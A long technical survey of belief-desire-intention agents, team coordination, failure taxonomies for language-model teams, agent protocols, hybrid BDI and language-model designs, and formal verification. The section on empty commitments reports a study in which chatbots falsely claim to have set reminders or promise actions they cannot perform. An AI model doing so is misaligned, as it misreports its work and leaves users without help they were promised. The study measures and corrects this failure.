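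STEAM limits how often agents send messages, because a radio message could reveal a helicopter's position. An agent that learns a team task has ended tells the others if:

```
τ × C_mt  >  C_c
```

Here τ is the probability that the teammates don't already know, C_mt is the penalty to the team if they carry on without knowing, and C_c is the penalty for sending the message. Suppose a pilot thinks there is a 20% chance that the others don't know a battle has ended, and that leaving them there would lose the team 50 points. The expected loss is 10 points, so a message is worth sending if its penalty is 3 points, but not if it is 12. STEAM used rough values such as "low" and "high", and people had to supply the penalties.

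Tambe reports that STEAM dealt with all nine failures, though it could not always save the mission. If the only scout crashed and nobody could replace it, the company now recognised this and flew home instead of waiting. The programmers reused all the STEAM rules in a second helicopter domain without writing any new coordination rules, but reused only 38% of them in simulated football, where the players had trouble recognising what their teammates were doing.

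A "cautious" team that always communicated completed the same missions but sent 10 to 20 times as many messages. A "reckless" team that sent very few got stranded in the main test. These experiments support selective communication more strongly than joint intentions, because Tambe did not report success rates for the old coordination plans and STEAM under the same conditions. STEAM teams took part in about ten military exercises, and the expert pilots who defined the missions evaluated the teams favourably.

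Nick Jennings had a similar experience in industry. *Controlling Cooperative Problem Solving using Joint Intentions* describes his use of GRATE, a general cooperation program, to manage electricity transport and diagnose faults in a particle accelerator's controller. The agents cooperated usefully until something unexpected happened, according to his *Coordination Through Joint Intentions in Industrial Multi-Agent Systems*. Jennings responded with the theory of joint responsibility, which commits team members to a common plan as well as a common goal. A member that finds the plan no longer works must tell the others, even if the goal is still achievable.

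Jennings then compared groups using joint responsibility against selfish problem solvers and against groups whose cooperation emerged from their members' interactions. The task was electricity management, where agents had to make decisions with partial and imprecise information. Groups using joint responsibility remained highly coherent even when conditions changed fastest.

### How teams of language models fail

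Teams of language models typically divide a job into roles, such as planner, programmer and tester, and pass text between them. In 2025 Cemri and co-authors published the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which classifies how such teams fail. They analysed more than 200 traces (records of runs) from seven software frameworks and identified 14 kinds of failure in three broad categories. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives each category's share of the failures, and *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) defines the categories.

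| Category | Share of failures | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and system design | 41.8% | Agents violate their task or role, or have no clear condition for stopping. |
| Misalignment between agents | 36.9% | Agents restart a conversation, drift off the task or ignore what another agent contributed. |
| Task verification | 21.3% | Agents check results badly or not at all. |

*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports that a larger collection of the team's data has 1,642 traces. The percentages are shares of the failures, not measures of how often teams fail.

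Some of these failures resemble those of Tambe's helicopters. A pilot that destroys a vehicle without telling anyone is withholding information, one of MAST's 14 kinds of failure. A duty to inform would address that directly, but withholding information may be a small part of the problem. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to its own investigation agents. Withholding information accounted for 0.8% of the failures and ignoring another agent's input for 1.9%, while drifting off the task accounted for 7.4% and accepting wrong output as correct for 9.1%.

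An agent with a joint intention reports what it believes, so if it wrongly believes the work is finished, it will spread that error to its team. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case of this in a team that estimated probabilities by passing work along a chain. Later agents did not check whether earlier ones had found any real evidence, and the team ended up confident without a basis. In another case, more communication made the team worse because agents criticised each other's estimates until the one holding a correct minority view gave it up.

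Cemri and co-authors concluded that better models would not remove all these failures, because capable individuals can also fail in a badly designed organisation. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) cites this conclusion to argue for redundancy, where several agents do the same step and compare results. The point about organisation still holds, but the original shares of failures in each category come from models now well behind the best, and those shares may have changed.

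Adding BDI-like parts to the prompt has had mixed results. In *Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Kostka and Chudziak (2026) had three agents supply a simulated city with food, medicine and security. Some agents had to write down what they expected their teammates to do. Others wrote down their own beliefs, which a logic program checked for contradictions. GPT-4o did well with or without these additions. Stronger models sometimes coordinated better when they predicted their teammates' actions, but weaker ones often predicted wrongly and coordinated worse. The logic program prevented some errors, though vague wording limited what it could catch. All the models tested were old by 2026.

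A different approach is to compare agents' intentions before they act. Markaj, Höfer and Gehlhoff (2026), in *Towards an Intention Abstraction Layer for Autonomous Industrial Systems*, point out that FIPA-ACL lets agents exchange goals but doesn't store them or check them against each other. In their prototype, a production scheduler plans a batch that will use 92% of a plant's peak load from 14:00 to 16:00, while an energy manager plans to keep the load below 80% from 13:00 to 17:00. A language model translates both plans into a fixed format, and ordinary code finds the conflict and suggests running the batch later.

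This check extends Bratman and colleagues' compatibility filter from one agent to several. The prototype handled one scenario in a simulated plant, so it shows that the check can work but not how many real conflicts it would find. The check also depends on agents declaring their intentions accurately.

Companies increasingly want agents from different owners to work together, which creates further problems. MAST is based on teams whose members shared a workspace and a central coordinator. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that have private information and work for different people or organisations. Some MAST failures, such as losing a shared conversation history, can't occur in this setting, while other failures occur only in it. The same act can also serve one owner and be a failure for another. For instance, if a supplier's agent keeps its lowest acceptable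 price secret, the buyer's agent lacks useful information but the supplier gets what it wanted. A theory of joint intentions doesn't resolve this, because the agents may share only part of a goal.

### What MCP and A2A leave undefined

Two current standards serve some of the purposes KQML was designed for. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google announced in April 2025, connects agents to each other. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) describes both specifications. Both use JSON-RPC, a standard format for requesting an operation from another program. A2A also defines Agent Cards, which list what an agent can do, and a set of task states, such as working, completed or failed.

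A2A's rules let an agent find another agent, give it a task and follow its progress. They don't define what the agents believe or intend, or what makes a report of completion true. An A2A message has no standard performative to distinguish a promise from a prediction. If a supplier's agent writes "the parts will arrive on Friday", the buyer's agent has to work out which of the two it is. A2A avoids the problem of unverifiable mental states by leaving the meaning of messages out of the standard. Singh's commitments could supply that meaning, since two companies can agree on what counts as delivery without inspecting each other's agents.

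Another gap, according to Albayaydh and Zhao, is that neither protocol makes negotiation fair or efficient. They tested two models in a sealed-bid auction whose rules make it best to bid exactly what the item is worth to the bidder. One model did so in all 30 trials, the other in only one. The item still went to the right bidder every time, because the second model's bids were close to its true values. In a bargaining test, the models reached agreement in about 97% and 93% of trials, which left little room to improve. Giving the agents a fixed sequence of offers and replies raised both rates to 100%.

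### Promises an agent cannot keep

A commitment is useful only if the agent can carry it out. Tang and colleagues study chatbots that say things like "I'll remind you tomorrow" even though they will not run again until the user writes. They call this an *empty commitment*, a promise of later action that neither the agent's tools nor the surrounding software can perform. Unlike a broken promise, it is already impossible to keep when the agent makes it, so a checker can detect it from the reply and the list of tools, without waiting to see whether the reminder arrives or examining what the model believes.

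Tang and colleagues distinguish three reasons why an agent's promise may be empty. The agent may lack the ability, as when it promises an email but has no email tool. It may not be running when it needs to act. Or it may promise that somebody else will act, for example that a colleague will call back, but have no way to pass on the request. They also count two related failures: claiming to have set a reminder without making the tool call, and promising a reminder that the agent could set but doesn't.

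The benchmark has 293 requests for reminders, callbacks, monitoring and similar services. Four open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters failed in 45.9% of their replies when they had no tools and no information about when they would run. They made an empty commitment in 37.2% of replies and claimed to have done something that had never happened in 8.7%. The failure rate was lower for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, at 4.4%, mostly because it told users what it could not do.

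The exact rates are uncertain. Compared with human judgements, the checker flagged too many replies, and correcting for this puts the smaller models' failure rate at 31.5% or more. About half the requests came from templates that Tang and colleagues wrote, and models failed on these more often than on requests from real voice-assistant data (51.7% against 26.2%). GPT-6.1 Sol judged the replies, including its own.

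Giving the smaller models a scheduling tool reduced their failure rate to 14.8%. Tang and colleagues then tried three remedies. The table shows the changes in percentage points. Over-refusal means declining a request the agent could have fulfilled.

| Remedy | Failures without tools | Failures with a scheduler | Over-refusal with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| State when the agent runs and what it remembers | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
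| Instruct it to call the right tool or say that it can't help | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check each reply and have the model rewrite bad ones | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

Rewriting works best on these measures, but it only removes the false promise of a reminder from the reply. The user still doesn't get a reminder. To fix that, the harness could treat a promise as a goal and hold the reply until the scheduler confirms an entry.

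A BDI agent can still make empty promises. For example, a Jason programmer can write a plan that sends "I will remind you" and does nothing else. But the promise is in the program's text, so a developer can find it before running the agent and check whether any plan carries it out.

### ChatBDI: translating between people and BDI agents

ChatBDI is intended to combine the convenience of natural language for people with the defined effects of performatives on BDI agents. It uses a language model as a translator, while the BDI program decides what to do. *ChatBDI* (Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando, 2025) introduced the idea, and *Let Me Talk to You!*, by the same authors, gave the full design and tests later that year.

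An extra Jason agent acts as an interpreter. Suppose a user writes to an agent called maria that there is a bid of 255 euros for a flight from Paris to Athens on 15 December.

1. Before any conversation, the interpreter uses the performative "tellHow" to send maria new plans for sharing her vocabulary, listing her plans and reporting messages she can't process.
2. When the user's sentence arrives, the interpreter asks maria for her current beliefs and the terms in her plan rules.
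3. It converts the sentence and each term into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar meanings, and finds the closest term. If none is close enough, it tells the user that it hasn't understood.
4. A language model chooses the performative and fills in the details. The result is "tell" with the content bid(flight, december, 15, paris, athens, 255).
5. The interpreter sends this to maria as if it came from the user, and her own plans determine the response.

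The language model also translates the agents' replies back into natural language, which is easier because the performative is already explicit. Gatti and colleagues connected ChatBDI to existing Jason programs with only minor technical changes. In one demonstration, a person joined an auction among software agents and won with a second bid. The auctioneer's program treated the person like any other bidder.

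The translation into KQML was much less reliable. Gatti and colleagues tested it on 229 sentences from ten domains, such as banking, cooking and controlling a car, with several small models that ran on a laptop.

| Part of the translation | Average accuracy | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the closest term | 82.9% | 87.3% |
| Choosing the performative | 63.6% | Over 90% |
| Writing the exact content | 25.2% | 45% |

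The models got both the performative and the content right only 17.5% of the time. The complete process would probably do somewhat worse, because in the content test the models received terms of the correct type even when ChatBDI's own search would have missed them.

Many errors in choosing the performative came from questions phrased as statements, or from sentences like "tell me the price", which begin with "tell" but need an "ask" message. Some content errors were only wrong capital letters or quotation marks, which ordinary code could repair, but others were wrong terms or missing values. Larger models would probably do better, so these results are a poor guide to what the best models of 2026 could achieve.

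The errors matter because Jason acts on the translated message, not the user's sentence. If the translator turns "the back door is open" into an order to open the back door, the delivery robot gets a goal instead of a belief. The interpreter can report a message that an agent can't process, but it handles a well-formed message with the wrong price as a normal bid. Translating out of KQML is easier than translating into it, so a developer could have ChatBDI translate each message back into English and ask the user to confirm it before sending.

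## Ways of combining a BDI program with a language model

ChatBDI uses a language model only to translate and leaves every decision to the BDI program. Other designs give the model more control. We can sort them by what decides the agent's next action:

- In a *BDI-led* agent, the BDI program runs its usual cycle and calls the model for one job, such as reading input, proposing goals, writing plans or wording a reply.
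- In a *model-led* agent, the model runs the loop, and "belief", "desire" and "intention" are headings in its prompt. This is a hybrid only in a loose sense, because it contains no BDI program.
- In a *gated* agent, the model proposes what to do, and ordinary code decides whether to adopt each proposal, monitors its progress and drops it when necessary.

An unanswered booking request shows how these combinations differ. Suppose a user asks an agent to book a flight from Dublin to Lisbon on 12 May and a hotel for two nights. The agent finds a flight and sends the booking request, but the airline's system doesn't answer within 30 seconds. The airline may have made the booking before the connection dropped. The agent could buy two tickets if it tries again, or leave the user without one if it assumes the booking succeeded.

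| Design | What issues the booking call | What checks the result | Where the intention is stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDI-led | The interpreter, on reaching that action in a plan | Plan rules written by a programmer | The intention stack |
| Model-led | The model, by writing a tool call for the harness to run | The model, by reading the error message | Text in the context window |
| Gated | Code, after accepting the model's proposal | Code, using conditions stored with the intention | A record outside the model |

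### When the BDI program runs the cycle

In a BDI program, a tool call is an action in the body of a plan, and so is a call to a language model. These rules, in Jason's notation, would handle the trip:

```
T   +!trip(Request)       : true           <- ask_model(Request, City, Day); !flight(City, Day); !hotel(City, Day).
F   +!flight(City, Day)   : offer(X, City, Day) <- book(X).
R   -!flight(City, Day)   : true           <- find_booking(City, Day, Status); !settle(Status, City, Day).
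S   +!settle(found, City, Day).
N   +!settle(none, City, Day) : true       <- !flight(City, Day).
```

The language model's only job is to extract the city and the day from the user's message. If the flight booking times out, the action fails and the agent checks whether the airline has a booking. If it does, the agent goes on to the hotel. If not, the agent tries to book the flight again. The hotel booking stays on the intention stack throughout, so the agent can't forget it.

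The programmer had to foresee the lost reply, and these rules still don't cover a failed find_booking or check what the model returned. If the model reads "12 May" as 5 December, the program will book the wrong flight.

NatBDI, Ciatto and colleagues' plan generator, and Gatti and colleagues' ChatBDI are all BDI-led. Collier, Beaumont and Ciortea (2026) offer a more general tool in *astra-langchain4j*, which connects ASTRA, the AgentSpeak-style language, to LangChain4j, a Java library for calling language models. An ASTRA plan can now include an action that sends a prompt and stores the reply in a variable. The programmer writes the prompt as a template with blanks, and a second template extracts the answer from the reply. The BeliefRAG feature turns beliefs into sentences just before the program sends the prompt, so the belief on(a, b) becomes "block a is on top of b".

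They tried the library on three examples. The first copies a travel planner from AutoGen, a framework for teams of language models. Four agents using GPT-4o in turn propose an itinerary, suggest local activities, add language tips and write the final plan for three days in Nepal. A coordinating agent sends each one a FIPA request, waits for the reply and passes all the replies so far to the next. The example worked, but it only had to write a plan, not book anything. The published sketch of the coordinator also has no rule for handling an agent that agrees to do its part and then never replies.

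In the second example, noughts and crosses, ASTRA handled the turns and the model only chose a square. The opponent was a short program that always took the first free square. GPT-4o-mini consistently lost to it and sometimes chose a square already taken, and Gemini 1.5 Flash did no better. Asking the model to review its own move didn't help, because it sometimes rejected moves that would have blocked a loss, or rejected every available move. A version in which the model was first asked whether the player was in danger of losing beat the simple program consistently at one point, but began losing again when Collier and colleagues reran the same code on another day.

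The agent could have avoided the illegal moves, because its belief base contained the board. But the published sketch forwards the model's row and column without checking whether the square is free. A BDI program has to test a model's answer explicitly, just as it has to test a sensor reading.

The last example, Towerworld, involves stacking blocks. When the agent asked for one action at a time, the model could sometimes choose the first block but had trouble with the next move. Asking for the whole sequence worked for the tower a, b, c, but when Collier and colleagues asked for b, a, d, the model returned much the same plan. Here the program does check the results, by waiting after each action for a belief confirming that the gripper is holding the block or that the block is in place.

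Collier and colleagues drew six lessons. Three are about software: connecting a model took only a few lines of code, existing agent tools could reproduce popular language-model workflows, and some workflows that people build with several agents need only one. These lessons should still hold as models change. The other three are that models make inconsistent decisions, reason poorly about complex problems and react strongly to small changes in a prompt. The evidence for these three is a few informal trials with models that were already old when the paper appeared, and Corrêa and colleagues' planning results show how much newer models have improved.

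### When the model runs the loop

The prompt for a model-led travel agent might list the user's budget under "beliefs", the trip under "desires" and the flight booking under "intentions". The model then writes the booking call, and the harness runs it and returns the result. In some systems, such as the one in *Agent-Native by Design* (2026), software converts the model's inputs to the types the tool requires before the call runs. In our example the result is a timeout, and the model has to interpret it.

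The prompt in *Use and Disuse* (2026) instructs a model to organise its work as a stack of intentions, each with a label, a reason and a condition for being finished. It distinguishes a setback from a failure: "the attempt failed, the purpose stands, and the recovery nests beneath it." A model that follows these instructions would add the purpose "find out whether the airline made the booking", check, and only then decide whether to try again. Rule R does the same in the Jason program. But if the stack is only text, the model can describe the stack correctly and still send a second booking request.

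BDI prompting is popular for simulating people, where the headings often serve to describe a character. In *Large Language Models as Theory of Mind Aware Generative Agents* (2025), a character in a conversation speaks from its own beliefs, desires and intentions. The model reads a sample dialogue and proposes several combinations of these, and the software picks one at random. The beliefs tended to be common sense, so the researchers had the model produce opposite ones to give the characters more personality. These beliefs don't have to match anything in the character's surroundings, whereas a booking agent's belief about a flight has to match the actual flight.

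Ling, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *From Blueprint to Reality*, simulated cooperation among older people. A language model made each person's decision based on their beliefs about the situation, motives such as family recognition, and memories. When the researchers removed this BDI module, the cooperation rate fell by 71.6%, which would take it from about 0.80 to 0.23. General trust also fell, from 3.47 to 1.39.

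The module made the agents' decisions, so removing it took away much more than three headings. The fall is therefore weaker evidence for BDI than it looks, because it doesn't show how the agents would have behaved with an ordinary prompt containing the same situation, motives and memories.

In *Who and Where Am I?*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) simulated people going about their day in unfamiliar homes. Code kept each character's beliefs as a three-dimensional map of the objects the character had seen. GPT-4o used the map and a personality profile to produce desires, such as getting food, and then intentions for satisfying them. If the character didn't know where to find something, GPT-4o ranked the unexplored areas by how well they suited the current desire. For instance, a character who needed the bathroom would look near a sink first.

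With this guidance, the agent could plan for every desire on 65% of simulated days, compared with 45% when it explored without considering the desire and 5% when it didn't explore at all. There were 20 pairings of a character and a home, so the first two figures were probably 13 days and nine, and the difference could be due to chance. The comparison also tests whether it helps the agent to know what it is looking for, and the same information would presumably help if it were labelled a "task" instead of a desire.

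None of these simulations compares the BDI headings with a plain prompt containing the same information. The closest comparison is *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (2025), which gave a language model a formal vocabulary for mental states and the relations between them. In two of nine subtests, the model then found inconsistencies it had missed without the vocabulary. This suggests that precise definitions can sometimes help a model reason about mental states. It is weak evidence for the headings alone, because the vocabulary added content as well as labels and the model was tested on analysing agents' mental states, not on completing tasks. Results were also mixed for Kostka and Chudziak's agents, which wrote down their own beliefs or their expectations of teammates.

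### When the model proposes and code decides

A gated agent needs some way to represent an intention so that code can check it. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) defines an intention as a record with five parts. For the flight, it might look like this:

```
Target:       a confirmed seat from Dublin to Lisbon on 12 May
Priority:     high
Keep while:   the user wants the trip and the fare is under 250 euros
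End when:     the airline's system shows a booking reference
Permitted:    search for flights, book one flight, look up a booking
```

*Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) describes three controls that code can apply to such a record. An adoption filter decides whether a proposal becomes an intention. An execution monitor checks whether circumstances still support the intention. A reconsideration policy specifies how often, and after what signals, the agent replans. Together, these controls serve the same functions as Bratman and colleagues' compatibility filter and Schut and Wooldridge's `reconsider` function, but with a language model supplying the proposals.

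With these controls, the booking would go as follows.

1. The model proposes a flight. The adoption filter checks the fare, the format of the request and the agent's permissions, and may ask the user to approve.
2. The code stores the intention and sends the booking request with an idempotency token, a unique code that lets the airline's system recognise a repeated request.
3. The request times out, so the code sends it again with the same token. If the first request went through, the airline's system returns that booking and doesn't make another.
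4. If the code reaches its limit on retries or the fare rises above 250 euros, the reconsideration policy has the model propose something else.
5. If the agent has already booked the hotel and no flight is available, the code runs a compensating action, which here means cancelling the hotel.

The model doesn't have to interpret the timeout. But the third step works only if the airline's system supports these tokens. Otherwise the code has to look up the booking first, as rule R does.

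Nowaczyk summarises the approach as "models propose, architectures dispose". *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026) gives almost the same name to one of its thirteen ways of coupling language models with rules. Its program gives each task a list of permitted actions and a maximum number of steps. If the model proposes an action that is not on the list, the program refuses it and records the reason, "action not granted for this task". The program records a task as completed only if it has the evidence that the task's rules require, so the model's statement that a booking is done is not enough.

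*Intent-Driven Computing* (McCann, 2026) builds the gate into a programming language. A program in this language can only produce a description of an action, which the surrounding software checks against a policy, records and then carries out. Checking a finite description avoids the obstacle posed by Rice's theorem, which implies that no general method can determine what an arbitrary program will do. For example, the software can read the amount in a described payment and check whether it exceeds a limit. In Markaj and colleagues' industrial prototype, several agents share such records, and the software registers, monitors and retires their intentions while the plant is running.

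A gate rejects only proposals that violate its conditions. A flight to Lisbon that leaves at four in the morning satisfies the record above, even if the user would never have chosen it. Adding conditions helps, but someone has to think of them, which brings back some of the work of writing plan rules. Too many conditions could also block good proposals.

One agent can combine these designs. Lawton and colleagues' question-answering agent stores each intention with a success condition that code can check without calling the model, and it moves to the next step only when that condition is met. Within a step, the model runs its own loop of tool calls. A travel-booking agent built this way would not start booking the hotel until it had a flight reference, but it could still buy two plane tickets while trying to get that reference.

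### What researchers have built so far

Agiollo and Omicini surveyed 98 papers that use machine learning in BDI agents or in agents they considered similar. They sorted the papers by the part of the BDI cycle that used a learned model, putting some in more than one category.

| Part of the cycle | Papers |
|---|---|
| Sensing | 8 |
| Revising beliefs | 7 |
| Representing beliefs | 46 |
| Representing desires | 6 according to the text, 15 in the survey's table |
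| Generating options | 0 |
| Planning, which the survey treats as part of intentions | At least 35 |

The last figure follows from their finding that 81 papers cover representing beliefs, planning or both. Some of the uncertainty about desires may come from agents that represent them only implicitly, for example in a language model's internal state. Even the seven papers on revising beliefs mostly describe turning sensor data into beliefs and say little about resolving conflicts between beliefs.

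Agiollo and Omicini suggest that researchers avoid using learned models for steps that need strict checking, because such models are hard to verify. This makes sense for generating options, where an invented goal could misdirect every later step. Lu and colleagues have since used a language model for something close to this step in a simulation, where it produces desires from a profile and a map. An absurd desire does little harm to a simulated character, but a travel-booking agent could spend the user's money on one.

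Many of the survey's 98 papers describe ordinary language-model agents that the survey itself classifies in BDI terms. It includes ReAct, for example, because the text in ReAct's prompt can serve as a belief base. The survey's totals are therefore weaker evidence about BDI programs than they seem.

Public code was available for 38 of the papers, and 31 of those concerned agents based on language models. Since 50 papers used language models in some way, roughly 62% of them came with code, compared with about 15% of the rest. Agiollo and Omicini take this as a sign that recent researchers care more about reproducibility. A developer who wants to add a learned model to an established BDI language has much less to start from. The survey found no framework for connecting advanced learned sensing to languages such as Jason.

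### Delay, cost and translation

Every call to a large model adds delay and cost, and the number of calls depends heavily on the design. Suppose the airline never received the first booking request. A model-led agent might call the model six times: to search for flights, book one, look up the booking after the timeout, book again, book the hotel and write the final message. Each call includes a longer history than the last. The Jason program calls the model only once, to read the request.

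A gated agent can also need few model calls. Nowaczyk describes ReWOO, in which the model writes a complete plan with placeholders for results it doesn't have yet. Code runs the tools and fills in the placeholders, and the model then writes the answer. The trip could take two calls if code handled the timeout. Nowaczyk cites evaluations in which ReWOO used substantially fewer tokens and handled tool failures better. Those gains come from planning ahead, though, and would not require BDI.

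Adding BDI stages can also make an agent slower. Lawton and colleagues' agent may call the model four times before taking its first step, once each to read the question, define the intention, search the plan library and write a new plan. The search prompt contains the whole library, so each search costs more as the agent stores more plans. Nowaczyk recommends setting fixed limits on steps, time and spending, and recording the reason whenever the agent stops. These limits prevent excessive spending, but if one stops the travel agent after it has booked the flight and before it has booked the hotel, the code still has to decide what to do about the flight.

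Translation between the two kinds of representation causes subtler errors. A BDI program can test whether a belief is absent. In Towerworld, the program represents an empty gripper by the absence of any belief of the form holding(X). BeliefRAG turns only existing beliefs into sentences, so when the gripper is empty, the prompt doesn't mention it, and the model has to infer that it is empty from the omission. The programmer could fix this by adding a sentence for the empty gripper, but would first have to notice the problem.

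Degrees of confidence are another difficulty. A learned model may be 70% sure that a message asks for a flight on 12 May, but a Jason belief base either contains the date or doesn't. Agiollo and Omicini warn that neural networks can be overconfident, so the 70% may be too high. They describe one cautious solution, a 2021 system by Montagna and colleagues in which a learned model's proposed action is stored in a Jason agent's belief base as a suggestion. The agent's rules then determine whether to follow it or rely on an expert's knowledge.

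Gated agents have a version of this problem because they store the same information in two places. If the code drops the flight intention when the user cancels, the conversation history may still contain the model's plan to book it. The model could propose the flight again, and the gate would have to detect that the user no longer wants it.

Bădică and colleagues think BDI is a valuable way to structure language-model agents, and others promise that it will make these agents more transparent, reliable or easier to build. Researchers have measured only some of these benefits. NatBDI scored higher with plan rules than without them, and Arjmandi's agent kept to its plan when code stored the plan, though the agent completed no levels. Collier and colleagues report that their library was easy to use, but they didn't compare development time with another approach. Nowaczyk's case for reliability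 is design advice based on engineering practice, and none of Collier and colleagues' examples includes a booking tool that fails. A useful experiment would give the same model and tools to a BDI-led, a model-led and a gated travel agent, make some booking requests time out, and count the duplicate tickets, missing tickets and calls to the model.

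## Verifying BDI programs and hybrid agents

A developer could test the delivery robot on a hundred sequences of doors opening and closing and still miss the one that makes it fail. Model checking can cover them all because it explores every state the robot's program can reach. The checker either confirms that a stated property holds in every run or returns a run that violates it. BDI programs suit this method because the checker can read their beliefs, goals and intentions directly. It can't read them in a language model, which limits what anyone can prove about a hybrid agent.

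### Searching every run

Each row in the delivery robot's table of cycles is one state of the program, made up of its beliefs, waiting events and intentions. The table follows a single run, in which the front door closes in cycle 3. A checker would also follow the run in which the door stays open, and every other possible run. The states and the steps between them form a graph. When the search reaches a state it has already visited, it goes back to the last choice it hasn't fully explored. The search can therefore finish even if the robot's program never stops, as long as the number of different states is finite.

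*Model checking agent programming languages* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2011) describes AJPF, a model checker for BDI programs. AJPF extends Java PathFinder, which runs a Java program on a special virtual machine that can return to earlier choices. The researchers also wrote Java classes for building interpreters, so AJPF can handle several BDI languages. Most of their examples use Gwendolen, a BDI language whose plan rules resemble Jason's. A Gwendolen agent keeps trying its plans for an achievement goal until it believes it has achieved the goal.

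AJPF checks the program itself, so nobody has to show that a separate model of the program is accurate. Properties combine "not", "or" and operators for time, such as □ (always) and ◇ (eventually), with five operators for agents:

```
B(ag, f)   f follows from agent ag's beliefs
G(ag, f)   f is one of ag's goals
I(ag, f)   f is one of ag's goals, and ag has selected a plan for it
A(ag, f)   the last action that changed the environment was f, done by ag
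P(f)       f is true in the program's environment
```

These definitions refer to the program's data, whereas the BDI logics refer to possible worlds. An agent believes only what its interpreter can derive, which avoids the problem of logical omniscience. However, the language can't express one agent's beliefs about another's beliefs.

To check a property, AJPF searches for a run that satisfies its negation. It turns the negation into a Büchi automaton, a finite-state machine that accepts or rejects infinite runs, and advances this machine alongside the program. Any run the machine accepts is a counterexample.

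### A property for the delivery robot

Suppose the robot must never intend to enter a room that it believes is forbidden. For the laboratory, the property is:

```
□ ¬( I(robot, reach(lab)) ∧ B(robot, forbidden(lab)) )
```

AJPF's language has no way to write "for every room", so the developer needs one such formula per room.

A checker would find a run in which the robot believes the laboratory is forbidden and still accepts a delivery there, because its rules for reaching a room require only an open door. The programmer can remove this run by adding "not forbidden" to the context of each rule. But another run remains, in which the robot sets off and then learns that the laboratory is now forbidden. The robot keeps its intention because the program doesn't check the context again.

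The programmer could add a rule that drops the intention when the new belief arrives. The property might still fail, because the robot may be handling another event for a cycle or two before it reacts. If that short overlap is harmless, the property should be about entering the laboratory, not intending to:

```
□ ¬( A(robot, enter(lab)) ∧ B(robot, forbidden(lab)) )
```

This version is flawed too. If the robot enters with permission and the ban begins before anything else happens, entering is still the last action, so AJPF would wrongly report a violation.

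### Satellites in formation

In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues checked a Gwendolen program for a satellite that flies in formation. The satellite requests a route to its position from conventional software, follows it, and switches to a spare fuel line if a thruster breaks. The researchers had already tested the program in simulation, where another program introduced faults, and on satellite hardware in a laboratory.

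Each time the agent acted, AJPF explored every combination of the sensor reports that the researchers had allowed the agent to receive in that check, rather than simulating an orbit. The researchers wrote their assumptions about the rest of the system, such as "if the agent asks for a route, it eventually gets one", into the property being checked.

| Property | Thrusters that may break | States | Time |
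|---|---|---|---|
| If the agent gets a route and the route works, it eventually believes it is holding its position. | None | 33 | 10 s |
| The same, if switching fuel lines also repairs the thruster. | One | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| If the agent gets a route, it eventually believes either that it is holding its position or that a thruster is broken. | Three | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |

The checks revealed situations that the earlier tests had missed, such as a thruster reporting a new fault after the agent had abandoned the manoeuvre, or breaking again after a successful repair. The researchers added plan rules for these cases. This is good evidence that model checking can improve a BDI program that already seems to work.

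The table also shows how quickly the verification work grows. When the researchers tried to extend the second property to all three thrusters, the automaton became too large to build in a reasonable time.

### A car joins a platoon

*Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (Kamali, Dennis and colleagues, 2016) checks a program for cars that travel in a platoon, where a person drives the front vehicle and the others follow automatically. To join, a car sends a request to the leader, which instructs another car to open a gap of about 17 metres. The leader then approves the request, and the joining car's driver changes lane. The car takes control of its speed and, once it is less than 20 metres from the vehicle in front, its steering.

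One requirement is that a car must not start changing lane before it has the leader's agreement. With shorter names, the property for car 3 is:

```
□ ( G(car3, join) → ( ¬A(car3, change_lane) W B(car3, agreement) ) )
```

W means "unless", so the car doesn't change lane unless it first believes it has the agreement. Checking the agent took around 12 hours. The program Kamali and colleagues checked also controlled cars in a driving simulator, and they had tried the system on small outdoor robots.

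AJPF could not handle timing or a whole platoon. For those, Kamali and colleagues built a simpler model by hand, with a leader and three cars, and gave it to Uppaal, a checker for systems with clocks. Uppaal took less than three seconds to verify properties such as a joining time of between 50 and 90 seconds. They proved that the AJPF and Uppaal results can be combined, because none of their requirements mixes beliefs with deadlines. The proof relies on the hand-built model matching the agent program, which they tested by extracting properties from the model and checking them on the program.

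The verified program lacked two procedures for handling delayed messages, one to keep the platoon safe during a short delay and one to dissolve it after a serious delay. When the researchers added them, AJPF could no longer verify any property. The verification therefore did not cover message delays, which are among the situations where safety matters most.

Checking each part separately makes later changes easier. *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (2018) reuses an existing agent program with minor changes, without needing to verify the program's earlier platooning properties again.

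### Why checking takes so long

An agent that can receive ten independent yes-or-no reports has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations of input each time it checks for them. In their 2011 experiments with auctions and contracts, Dennis and colleagues found that the number of states also grew exponentially with the number of agents.

Running the interpreter is also slow. On a version of the program for Bordini and Hübner's garbage-collecting robots on Mars, AJPF took nine hours to explore 23,655 states. Spin, a widely used model checker, took 65 seconds on an earlier translation of the program, which had 333,413 states. AJPF is slower because each step between states can involve executing a lot of Java code.

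Dennis, Fisher and Webster, in *Two-Stage Agent Program Verification*, used AJPF to build the graph of states once and then exported it to other checkers, including Spin. Building the graph is slow, but a developer can reuse it for many properties. Exporting also reduces the risk of an error in the checker, because Spin's developers have improved it for decades, while AJPF's own search algorithm has had much less scrutiny.

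### A proof about beliefs

The laboratory property concerns the robot's beliefs. If the robot's list of forbidden rooms is out of date, it can satisfy the property and still enter a forbidden room.

Dennis and colleagues prefer to prove that the agent never chooses something it believes is bad, and to state any assumptions about the world separately. They argue that nobody can model the real world completely, so a proof that "nothing bad happens" always depends on assumptions, which may be hidden in the model's code.

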